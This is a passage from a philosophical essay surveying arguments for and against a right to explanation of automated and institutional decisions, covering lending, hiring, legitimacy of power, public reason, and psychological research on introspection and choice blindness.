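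It is not obvious which private institutions this covers. If every bank has its own criteria, one refusal does Nora little harm because she can try another bank. Vredenburgh accepts that a society that made banks use several scoring models would owe people less personalised explanations. But if the banks all buy the same score, going elsewhere will not help her. The same refusal letter could therefore satisfy the right in one market and violate it in another, which is consistent but would be awkward to write into a law.

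A more basic objection is that people value self-advocacy only as a way to get good decisions. If a benefits office never made mistakes, nobody would need to hold it to account. Vredenburgh could reply that people would still need to know its rules so they could plan, and would still want a say in them. I accept that as a case for publishing the rules, but it gives the office no reason to explain an individual decision. The case for doing that depends on real offices making mistakes.

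Opacity hinders self-advocacy, as it did in Washington, but removing it may not help much. Vredenburgh acknowledges that a person cannot use an explanation to overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeal. She adds that people sometimes need detailed advice only because there are so few routes to a good job, and that opening more routes may be better than explaining the existing ones more fully.

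### What the right would require

The right she proposes is a claim right, meaning that people can demand an explanation and the institution must give it. The explanation they can demand depends on what they need it for.

Representation, like accountability, requires giving people the rule and the main reasons in its favour. Vredenburgh calls this a rule-based normative explanation. Her example is the Federal Communications Commission, which asked the American public in 2017 about repealing its net neutrality rules. If the agency had asked only whether internet providers should treat all transmissions equally, many people would not have understood the question or known what to consider in answering it. Agencies that propose a rule therefore have to publish the reasons for it.

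To plan, people need a rule-based causal explanation, which combines the rule with general facts about what tends to produce the result the rule rewards. A lender would tell Nora what it looks for and what generally helps people repay their loans, but it would not have to trace what caused her own application to fail.

Vredenburgh prefers general causes partly because they are harder to game. Suppose a ranking of universities counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare. Universities that know this may build gyms and do nothing else for their students. If they knew what improves welfare, they might do that instead.

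A lender's model may not reward what makes someone a better borrower. If regular saving helps people repay but the model has no record of savings, Nora could save for two years and get the same score. Vredenburgh includes the rule because a lender may favour one way of becoming creditworthy over another. But the lender may not be able to state the rule when training has produced it.

Computer scientists often propose giving people counterfactual explanations, which state what different inputs would have changed the output. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that these explanations help people get what they want but also give the state more power over them. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to get their child back, such as moving house or having mental health treatment. The parents could hardly refuse, and they could not examine why the change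 would help. Existing methods usually produce only a few of the possible counterfactuals, so whoever selects them shapes the parents' choices.

This objection applies less to Vredenburgh's general causes, because outside researchers can check whether, say, treatment for alcoholism makes children safer. Nobody outside the agency can do the same for a claim that a particular change would affect a family's score.

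### Kyle Behm's red score

In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, that the companies were using the tests to discriminate.

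Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm, but he had one piece of evidence, and it was enough for his father to act on. This is a problem for the premise that explanations protect self-advocacy better than the alternatives, because evidence alone may suffice and is usually easier to provide.

Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably does not know that the employer used the score to measure trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful measure of it. To see what is wrong with the decision, she needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

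This is a good reply, but it may support a different conclusion. Behm differed from other rejected applicants because he had an expert, not because he had an explanation. If everyone had free expert help, which Vredenburgh also wants, evidence might be enough for them too. The expert would still need to learn what the test was supposed to measure, but an agency with the power to question employers could find that out. The employer would then owe its reasons to the agency and might never have to give them to the applicant.

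*Beyond Explanation* (2026) extends the argument for evidence. A refused borrower may learn that her credit history was too short and her debts too high but still be unable to show that the decision was wrong. The paper proposes letting people rerun a decision with altered inputs, so they can produce evidence for an appeal without seeing inside the model. Nora could use this to discover that her job changes had lowered her score. She would still need a view on whether job changes ought to count, and Vredenburgh's normative explanation would help her form one.

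### What explanations cost

Vredenburgh takes the objection from cost seriously and states it as a dilemma. A simple explanation is cheap but may leave out details the person needs, while a detailed one is accurate but most people cannot use it without paying for an expert. Institutions could tailor each explanation to the person who receives it, but they would have to collect a lot of data about everyone and document every small step.

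She answers that institutions owe people only a high-level description of the rules, with free expert help to interpret it. Her example is the Australian government's system for detecting benefit overpayments, which spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in half the year and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. The system would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and demand money back. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people like her could see the mistake without knowing anything more about their own cases.

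The example supports publishing rules that somebody wrote. A person chose to average the income, and one sentence was enough to describe the method. For a model with thousands of learned weights, Vredenburgh, like Baum and colleagues, would fall back on a simpler model that approximates it.

Suppose a bank's simple rule agrees with its real model on 95 per cent of applications. If 10,000 people apply, the rule will predict the wrong decision for 500 of them. Those who met the rule but were refused at least have something to complain about. Applicants refused under both the rule and the model may be worse off than they look, because the two can lead to the same refusal for different reasons. If Nora fails the rule because of her income, but the model marked her down for missed payments, the rule misleads her as the branch manager's letter did.

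Vredenburgh concedes that some decision processes may allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations. What follows, in her view, depends on the stakes:

- If little is at stake, the right does not apply.
- If a great deal is at stake and the institution imposes harms or distributes entitlements, it may not use an opaque process that leaves people unable to learn how to comply.
- If a great deal is at stake but the institution distributes benefits, more abstract explanations will do, provided that everyone is equally well placed to use them.

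She treats credit as an entitlement and thinks one lender's decision usually matters more than one employer's. The comparison is questionable when many employers use the same kind of test, as Behm's did.

The free experts would work somewhat like caseworkers. When Indiana tried to automate welfare decisions, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing. Experts who see many cases can also find patterns that no individual could. American regulators, for example, treat it as a warning sign if an employer hires one group at less than about 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. An adviser with two hundred clients may be able to estimate that rate, which a single rejected applicant cannot calculate.

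Pamuk doubts that experts are a safe remedy, arguing that technical disclosures mostly empower specialists from private companies, who become unaccountable intermediaries. Vredenburgh has advocates for ordinary people in mind, but she expects decision-makers to provide access to these advocates. A bank's customers would have reason to question the independence of an adviser the bank was paying.

### Karlan and Kugelberg's reply

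Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) attack the conclusion directly in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. They consider three versions of the right. The first is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. The second rests on public reason, the idea that those who exercise power must justify it in terms that citizens can accept. The third, which is closest to Vredenburgh's, is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They argue that these rights are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what their defenders want.

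A benefits office that wrongly stops someone's payments illustrates all three objections. If a second official will review the case afresh on request, the claimant can get her money back without learning what went wrong, so she seems not to need an explanation. If the office used a model that even its engineers cannot interpret, it has no explanation to give. And if the aim is to reduce wrongly stopped payments, regularly testing the model may prevent more of them than explaining each one would.

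Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand, without good reason, more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and natural science policy. For instance, a government may use a climate model that few residents could understand to plan flood defences. This objection is weaker against Vredenburgh, who also applies the right to human bureaucracies, but she would still have to say whether those residents are owed more justification than they now get.

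The two philosophers concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision about an individual, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

I put more weight on the exception than they do, because a person usually cannot tell beforehand whether her case falls under it. Most defendants who see the prosecution's evidence find nothing in it that would clear them, but a court could not restrict disclosure to those who will find something. If nobody can pick out the cases in which an explanation is indispensable, the institution has to explain many decisions to catch a few bad ones. Whether that is worth doing depends on how rare the bad ones are and how much the explanations cost, and philosophical argument cannot settle either question.

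Institutions choose their models, which weakens the objection that giving reasons is impossible. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that this choice controls how opaque a decision is, that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, and that useful disclosures are often feasible even when a model cannot be explained. An institution can, for example, disclose what it designed the system to achieve and which data it used for training. If a bank buys an uninterpretable model and then cannot explain its refusals, that inability is a weak excuse because the bank's own choice caused it.

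*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists substitutes for explanations when nobody can explain individual decisions. Institutions could publish stable principles stating what the model is meant to do and not do, send short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer a predictable second look. This is close to what Vredenburgh asks for, except that it leaves out the free experts. Karlan and Kugelberg therefore have a stronger case against a right to know how a model reached its output than against a right to know the rules and the reasons for them.

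### When the criteria have to be discovered

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy but deny that it can support a general right to explanation. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check it). They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended" decisions, where the decision-maker cannot set the criteria in advance and has to discover them.

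A university panel choosing the head of a new research institute could list its criteria beforehand (publications, grants, management experience), and a rejected candidate could then check her record against the list. But during the interviews another candidate might describe a way of running the institute that nobody on the panel had thought of, and the panel might realise that this matters more than anything on the list. If it appoints him, it must cite a criterion it adopted after meeting him, and the rejected candidate cannot tell whether the panel learned something or simply liked him. If it keeps to its list, she can check the decision, but the university loses the better candidate.

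Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems. A hiring model may predict performance well because it has picked up patterns that no manager would have listed. If the employer had to explain every decision by criteria that applicants can check, it could not use those patterns. Requiring such "thick" explanations would therefore make decisions systematically worse. Cordasco and Véliz think that where people are still owed a thick explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

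How far the argument reaches depends on which decisions are open-ended. Granting a parking permit is not, because the council can write down everything that matters. Lending is harder to classify. The bank knows it wants borrowers who repay, but it has to discover which facts predict repayment. If fixing the goal is enough for the criteria to count as stipulated, the argument does not cover lending or many other uses of scoring models.

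Vredenburgh also asks for less than a full account of the decision. The university could give the candidate a rule and a reason without describing every step of the panel's thinking. But when a decision is open-ended, a rule general enough to be true may be useless. For example, nobody could work out how to prepare from "We appoint the candidate with the best vision for the institute."

A loss of accuracy counts against explainable models even when it is tolerable, but it does not settle the matter. *Accuracy is not all you need!* argues that a concern for good outcomes is itself a reason to want explainable decisions. In an invented example, an opaque model wrongly refuses 800 of 10,000 applicants who would repay, and none of the 800 can find the mistake. A simpler model wrongly refuses 900 but comes with explanations. If the explanations help one in nine of the 900 get the refusal reversed,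 the two systems end up equally accurate for good borrowers. If one in six succeeds, the simpler model leaves only 750 good borrowers without a loan.

Few people appeal in practice, and some would win appeals they should lose, so the real gain could be much smaller. But comparing the two models before anyone has appealed leaves out the effect of appeals, which explanations are meant to make possible.

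### Other grounds for the duty

Several philosophers defend a duty to the people affected by a decision that holds even if they cannot use an explanation. In a 2019 talk at NYU, Annette Zimmermann described one proposal, a right to justification, as a right to good reasons why using a machine learning system for a particular task is morally permissible, all things considered. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, focus on individual decisions and argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness, planning and the ability to contest decisions than seeing how the algorithm works.

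This proposal avoids much of the conflict with accuracy, because an institution can defend an accurate model without describing its inner workings. It also makes impossibility less of a problem, though Zimmermann notes that opacity may prevent people from telling whether a system is doing what it should, in which case its justification is also in doubt. The proposal does worst in the case that Karlan and Kugelberg concede. If the bank has mixed up Nora's file with someone else's, even a good defence of the model will not reveal the error. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, avoid this gap by asking for both justifications and descriptions of how the outcome came about.

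In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2025), Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration before deciding, and that using an automated system sometimes violates them. These duties are both epistemic and practical. A loan officer would violate his epistemic duty to Nora if he did not try to find out the facts that matter, and his practical duty if he knew them but gave them no weight. When he follows a score without knowing what it is based on, he may be violating either duty.

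On this view, the duty does not depend on whether Nora would appeal or could follow an explanation. An appeals process does not make the duty unnecessary, because a careful second look does not change the fact that nobody considered her properly the first time. Nor does the duty require free experts. If a model is impossible to interpret, that counts against using it. Grant and colleagues call this consideration weighty, but they do not say that opaque systems are always wrong, so a large enough gain in accuracy might outweigh it. The main limitation of this view is that an officer can consider Nora's case with great care and then tell her nothing. The duty requires him to have reasons, but a further argument is needed to show that he must share them.

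Respect for people as agents might require explaining a decision even to someone who cannot appeal and will never apply again. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that giving people adequate reasons is a significant part of respecting them as agents, and that agencies compromise this ideal when they rely on predictions nobody can explain. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) also appeal to people's capacity to deliberate, but do not propose a special rule for machines. This argument answers the objection that explanations are superfluous, but it doesn't make an opaque model easier to explain.

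Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022), derive the right from informed consent. When people agree to a company's terms, they consent based on some explanation of what it will do with their data. With machine learning, the company cannot say in advance what the model will infer or how the data will be used later, so the explanation is always incomplete. Doctors face the same problem, since no description of a treatment covers every risk. Kim and Routledge follow the philosopher Onora O'Neill in treating consent as partly a matter of trust. By asking for consent, the company invites people to trust it with what it cannot yet describe, much as someone making a promise does. They argue that being ready to explain afterwards contributes to this trust in a way nothing else can.

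Kim and Routledge distinguish a right to a remedial explanation, for people whom a decision has harmed or wronged, from a right to an updating explanation, for people who only want to know whether to keep trusting the company. Jamie Hansson would have a claim to the remedial kind. She and her husband David applied for Apple's credit card when it launched in August 2019. They filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher than his, but his credit limit was twenty times hers. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, said it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge think the company owed her a specific account of how the disparity arose, including the features it had used. According to CPO Magazine, they also imagine a new profession of "data interpreter" to mediate between the public and such systems, which resembles Vredenburgh's free experts.

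The appeal to consent avoids the objection that explanations rarely correct mistakes, because a user may want an update even if nothing has gone wrong. It is also compatible in principle with Cordasco and Véliz's argument, since they accept trust as a separate ground. Its weak point is the claim that only explanations can give people grounds for trust. Independent inspections, compensation for errors or an easy way to withdraw one's data might also do so. If a company offered all three but could not explain its model, it would not obviously have obtained consent on false pretences.

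Unlike self-advocacy, consent also supports a right to explanation in targeted advertising and on job search sites, where the stakes of any one decision may be too low for Vredenburgh's right to apply. But Kim and Routledge accept that the right to explanation loses much of its basis where an institution does not need consent or may justifiably do without it. For example, people do not consent to their tax assessments, and prisoners do not consent to their minimum terms.

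## The argument from legitimate power

Tax offices and prisons have a great deal of power over people and do not need their consent. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues that because of this power, institutions that govern people must be able to explain their decisions, and that they owe the explanation primarily to the political community as a whole. The final version appeared in Sobel and Wall (2024), *Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Volume 10.

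### Good ends are not enough

On Lazar's definition, someone has power over other people if he can shape their prospects, options, beliefs and desires and they cannot shape his. Lazar's first premise is that computational systems strengthen existing power and create new power. One of his examples is COMPAS, a secret risk score that American judges consult when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. In the past, people could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, which owns COMPAS, can now influence them by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

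The second premise is that using power for good ends does not make it permissible. Even a wise and kind dictator could change his mind, which leaves his subjects at risk. He also ranks above them and sets the terms of their shared life without them. Lazar therefore asks who holds power and how they exercise it, as well as what they use it for. Power has procedural legitimacy if those who hold it stay within limits, apply clear public rules consistently, and answer to people who can challenge and replace them. They have proper authority if they have a right to govern, which Lazar thinks must come from democratic authorisation. A grave emergency might excuse the lack of either, but only if nothing less objectionable would work.

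The third premise is that both standards require publicity, meaning that members of the community must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with authority. The last premise is that they cannot tell this without explanations.

### A state that governs well in secret

The argument depends most on its third premise. To support it, Lazar imagines a state that uses its power for good ends but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it follows proper procedures or has any right to rule. He thinks such a state lacks legitimacy and authority almost by definition.

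One objection is that the state might be following its rules perfectly even if citizens cannot check, just as a locked account book might be accurate. Lazar's most direct answer is that procedural legitimacy includes accountability, and citizens cannot hold anyone to account for breaches they cannot detect. He adds that a relationship consists partly of how the people in it understand it, so citizens who cannot tell whether the state treats them as equals do not have an equal relationship with it. This second answer is less convincing, because someone who thinks equality is about treatment will say that citizens can have an equal relationship with the state without knowing it, just as an employee can have equal pay without ever seeing her colleagues' pay.

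Lazar's argument about authority rests on a comparison with consent, which carries little moral weight if a person does not know what she is agreeing to. He also describes a town whose computer picks a hundred litter constables at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up a wrapper that somebody else dropped. A real constable's order would give the passer-by a reason to obey, but nobody can tell this constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give her authority and failed. The example shows that people must be able to find out who holds an office, but a badge would be enough for that. It leaves open how much they need to know about how an officeholder makes decisions. For that, Lazar has to rely on accountability and the comparison with informed consent.

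*The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* (Brinkmann, 2023) describes a similar case, in which Anthony's country conscripts him for a just war. Only the top politicians and diplomats know why the war is just, and Anthony can find no evidence that it is, however hard he looks. Forcing him to fight is troubling even though the war is just. A government might still be right to do it if revealing its reasons would lose the war, and Lazar's exception for emergencies could permit this. Publicity is then an important requirement that a government can sometimes override.

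### Who gets the explanation

Suppose a benefits agency secretly adopts a rule that no legislature approved, and the rule denies money to a man who was never entitled to it. He may have no valid complaint, since the result was right. Lazar thinks everyone else has one, because the agency acted in their name without their authority.

The duty therefore differs from the right that Vredenburgh bases on informed self-advocacy, although Lazar regards the two as complementary. The man cannot waive the duty on the public's behalf, and a private letter to him does not fulfil it. Karlan and Kugelberg's point that few individuals need an explanation does not count against the duty either. But the duty may do little for him. Lazar asks the agency to be able to explain its decisions when called on, not to explain each one, and in some cases an account of how the system works is enough.

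A reasonably competent citizen must be able to use the explanation, and it must give her a justified understanding. Lazar points out that QAnon followers feel they understand American politics. A reassuring explanation that leads people to trust a bad system fails his test, even if it is good public relations. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, also separate legitimacy from public approval, noting that Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect automated systems to mislead people more often, because software looks objective and people stop questioning what they use every day.

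### What the public would need to know

Lazar thinks publicity requires the public to know which rules the system applies and whether anyone changed them to suit the software, but it does not require a technical account of how a complex model works. The public also needs to know what data the developers used, so that it can object if, say, browsing history affects credit. It needs to know how robust the decisions are too, because if the engineers picked arbitrarily among several equally accurate models, some people lost out only because of that choice.

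An explanation must also identify the people who shaped the outcome and trace their authority back to the public. In copyright enforcement, for example, governments generally do not hold online platforms liable for pirated material if the platforms remove it promptly. The platforms have built software to find it, and because they want to avoid liability, they predictably remove too much. In Lazar's view, they are rewriting copyright law without authority, and a record of who decided what would reveal this.

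Lazar has another reason for wanting to know the grounds of official decisions. Someone who follows horoscopes and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He thinks a community is likewise less self-determining when its officials act on predictions that nobody understands.

This last argument is hard to reconcile with Lazar's claim that technical explanations are inessential. He also wants evidence that the features driving a model's output matter to the decision. If a model combines thousands of features, getting that evidence may take the technical work he says the public can do without. An agency could publish its rules, data and chain of command and still not know whether the model was using postcodes as a stand-in for race. Lazar can reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a model nobody can interpret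 would make an agency less legitimate without making it illegitimate.

### A borrower who rejects the method

Explanations do not end every dispute. Suppose Nora's bank tells her that its model rated her high risk partly because she scrolled quickly through the application and left out capital letters. Online lenders have used both signals, as Binns (2017) notes in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. The bank points to the model's good test results. Nora believes the figures but says other people's typing is no basis for judging her. She and the bank agree about how the model works, so telling her more about it will not settle their dispute.

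Binns, a computer scientist, defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to someone, and possibly to face a sanction if that person finds the justification inadequate. But it is hard to settle whose standards should apply. If the bank's standards apply, the procedure becomes a formality, but if Nora's do, anyone who distrusts statistics can veto even an accurate and fair system.

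Binns's solution is public reason, which requires the bank to justify its system by principles that all reasonable people could accept. He borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example that even if the Pope had a direct line to God's will, that would not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Binns extends the requirement from moral principles to standards of evidence. The bank therefore cannot defend its score by citing divine providence. If it tested the score with widely accepted methods, Nora cannot dismiss the result merely because she distrusts all statistics.

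The bank also has to defend what it chose to predict. In an invented example, 25 of every 100 borrowers like Nora fall three months behind at some point, but 18 of them catch up and 7 never repay. A bank that refuses everyone whose risk is 20 per cent or more will turn Nora down if its model estimates the risk of falling behind, and accept her if it estimates the risk of never repaying. The bank might say that chasing late payments is expensive, and Nora could accept that as a relevant reason even if she thought the bank gave it too much weight. If the bank chose late payment only because the records were easier to get, it has not given her a reason she could accept as relevant.

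Her complaint about typing is harder to settle. Binns mentions a European Union court case about women's tendency to drive more responsibly. Being a woman is correlated with careful driving but does not cause it, and some people think only causes are fair grounds for treating individuals differently. If all reasonable people thought so, the bank would have to do more than show that careless typists default more often. But reasonable people disagree about whether it is fair to judge one person by the behaviour of others, so a rule allowing the bank to do this and a rule forbidding it both seem to rest on contested views. Stone and Mittelstadt think public reason has a role but is unlikely to answer many of the questions that automated systems raise.

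Binns argues that institutions should justify their own systems, even though laws are already supposed to meet the standard of public reason, because legislators cannot foresee how every system will behave. Having to give a justification may not resolve the dispute, but it makes each institution spell out its goals and their limits, which may bring hidden violations of the law to light. It also restricts what decision subjects can complain about. If a letting agency removes a bias in favour of one religion from its records, applicants of that religion cannot object to losing their advantage.

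Public reason also applies to opaque models. Binns thinks that if the bank can say only that a neural network produced the score, people may decide that the bank's justification fails by default. Lazar would add that even excellent shared reasons for refusing Nora do not show who made the decision or what procedure they followed.

### Inspectors and representatives

A tax authority that published everything about its fraud model would help people evade tax. Lazar accepts that this kind of concern can sometimes override publicity, but he points out that the community can also receive explanations through its representatives. An army, for example, should explain its AI-assisted decisions to the elected representatives who oversee it, in a secure setting so that the enemy does not learn the explanation.

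If representatives can receive explanations for everyone else, perhaps expert auditors can too, but the public needs to hear more than that the model passed. Given only that result, citizens could not tell whether the auditor had checked anything, just as they could not tell what the secret state had done. Appointing a second auditor to check the first would leave them with the same problem. It would help more to publish who appointed the auditor, what standards she applied, how many decisions she tested, what went wrong and what the authority changed. Citizens could then judge her work without seeing the list of features that would help tax evaders.

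Audits can therefore replace public explanation of a model's details, as long as the public can see the standards auditors apply and has some control over who the auditors are. An auditor whom the bank chooses, pays and can dismiss does not represent the community.

### Offices that people already do not understand

Under Lazar's standard of publicity, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to establish what matters, but officials need not spoon-feed everyone. If citizens actually had to know, most governments would always have failed the test, since few people could say how their tax office chose whom to investigate even before it had a model. The Home Secretary's tariffs before Doody would still have done badly by Lazar's standard, because a prisoner could not discover what advice the minister had received or why he had departed from it.

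The problem is older than machine learning, as bad human offices show. Their failures do not excuse an opaque model, but they make it harder to claim that models are uniquely illegitimate. An agency that publishes its model's target, error rates and threshold may tell citizens more than it ever told them about its officials' habits.

### Whether a bank governs anyone

Lazar applies his strict standards to governing, by which he means setting, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. His lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), about online platforms and other software that connects people, distinguishes governing from influence. A platform governs when its software blocks uploads that infringe copyright, but choosing which advertisements to show people is only influence. Platforms govern partly because states have given them the job and partly because nobody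 else is doing it.

Good procedures do not give a company the right to govern. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its decisions about users' posts. He finds the board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but argues that it lacks authority because Facebook set it up unilaterally.

Lazar argues that staying on a platform does little to show that users accept its rule if they have no reasonable alternative, and that a choice between two badly run platforms gives neither of them authority. If the alternative is well run, the bad platform can claim authority because of its rival's good conduct, without behaving well itself.

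A bank is a less obvious case. It has power over Nora's prospects, and Lazar lists decisions about creditworthiness among his examples of power. But when it refuses her a loan, it is declining to make a contract, which does not look much like enforcing a norm. A credit bureau that sells the same score to every lender comes closer. If people across the country keep old accounts open because doing so raises their scores, the bureau is in effect setting norms for household finances, and the lenders' refusals enforce them.

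Even if the bank does govern, it may already be entitled to. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a power needs no further defence if an elected government has legitimated it through its laws, and they say this may cover many lenders, insurers and employers. They look for new relationships of power. When a court starts using COMPAS, Northpointe gains some power over detention that used to belong to the state, but it has not gone through any process that would make this power legitimate. A firm that sells Nora's bank a scoring model similarly gains some power over her.

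Lazar is less willing to let a legislature authorise private rule. He argues that the people a platform governs should authorise it themselves, and that many of them live outside the country that regulates it. This reply is good where a platform operates worldwide and shapes much of its users' lives, but weaker for a bank whose customers elect the legislature that regulates it. His argument therefore applies most clearly to public agencies and large platforms. It applies to an ordinary lender mainly through the companies that supply its scores.

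Binns's standard can apply to companies as well as governments, since on some accounts public reason applies to any exercise of decision-making power. But he allows that governments may face stricter demands than companies, and that some private choices face none. For example, people generally don't object when a dating site matches users by sex and sexual orientation.

### Love and trust

If a man loves a woman who does not love him back, she has power over his happiness. Lazar says this power needs almost no justification, because whom she loves is entirely up to her. He also thinks parents, and people whose power rests on trust, face less demanding procedural standards than the state does.

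A private institution might claim the same exception. A bank could say that it alone should decide whom to lend its money to, much as an American employer may dismiss an at-will worker without giving a reason. The stakes alone do not answer this claim, since a rejected lover may suffer more than a refused borrower. Lazar needs an account of which decisions belong to the decision-maker alone, and the publicity requirement does not provide one. If he replies that the bank governs and the woman does not, he assumes the point in dispute, which is whether a bank governs.

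Lazar discusses trust in his reply to the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a drug that works better over one whose effects their doctors can explain. Lazar accepts this but attributes it to special features of medicine. Trials can show whether the drug works, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and the two usually want the same thing. Bail is different because if a judge detains a defendant over a high risk score, nobody will ever know what the defendant would have done if released.

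This concession makes opacity tolerable for some systems, such as software that reads scans and has done well in trials, but it does not extend to everything a hospital does. When doctors decide which of two patients gets a kidney, the patients' interests conflict. Even if a model predicts very accurately who would live longer with the kidney, its accuracy cannot show that the hospital should rank patients by how long they would live.

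## Whether machines are held to a stricter standard than people

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the deployment of some neural networks. It did not propose a similar test for loan officers or judges. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues call this a double standard. They support a right to explanation but think that people who want to inspect a model's inner workings are asking for something no human decision-maker has ever provided.

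### The case for one standard

One argument about whether machines are held to a stricter standard than people uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. A physical explanation describes what a thing is made of, and a design explanation describes how its parts work together. An explanation from what Dennett calls the intentional stance describes beliefs and aims. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, her friends can understand why without knowing anything about her neurons.

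Zerilli and colleagues say that a judge's reasons have the same form as Mary's, though the judge has more beliefs to report. They would ask for the same kind of explanation from a model. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver which facts raised her premium, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than a tenth of her driving had been at night. Karlan and Kugelberg make a related complaint when they compare automated decisions with science policy.

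In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and that if they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent than people. The first premise depends largely on psychology.

### What people know about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

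In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. In fact, his coldness had made them dislike his accent. A hiring panel could easily make the same mistake about a candidate.

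Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their choices are mostly applying common theories about what causes such choices. The explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is not. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tested whether people knew what had caused their decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. A shopper might know that she compared the fabrics and settled on the fourth pair without knowing why it seemed better. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it is little help to a rejected candidate who wants to know what caused the rejection.

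Choice blindness experiments seem even more damaging. In the first, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants reported only 13 per cent of these swaps. IAI's *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* recounts that some praised details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have.

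The basic result has held up. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised version in Singapore, found that participants reported 16.9 per cent of swaps at the time. But the detection rate depends on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 per cent between sad ones, including swaps they mentioned only afterwards.

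People who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about a tenth of the adolescents objected to a swap at the time, but more than half said later that they had noticed. They might have said so to avoid looking foolish, so Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. They swapped the picture on eight of thirty trials, without sleight of hand, and showed it for five seconds. Pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not the participant reported the swap. Participants also admitted noticing swaps they had not reported.

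A widened pupil does not prove that someone consciously noticed the swap, but together with the admissions it suggests that choice blindness is partly reluctance to speak up. If so, people are more aware of their own choices than they seemed, but less candid about them. Someone who notices the swap and still explains why she prefers the picture is giving a reason she knows to be false, which is no better for a person who has to rely on it than a reason from someone who never noticed.

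Other evidence suggests that people can report the reasons for their choices fairly accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), participants repeatedly chose between two homes to rent, described in a table by features such as size and kitchen quality, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted each person's choices. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. When the choice was between films, it was 0.57. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes.

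Participants were not just inferring their weights from their choices. Other people, shown a participant's choices and paid more for accurate guesses, did noticeably worse at estimating the weights. However, about half the participants in the homes studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without them, the average correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.82. Some participants did worse than chance, and the researchers could not find out why.

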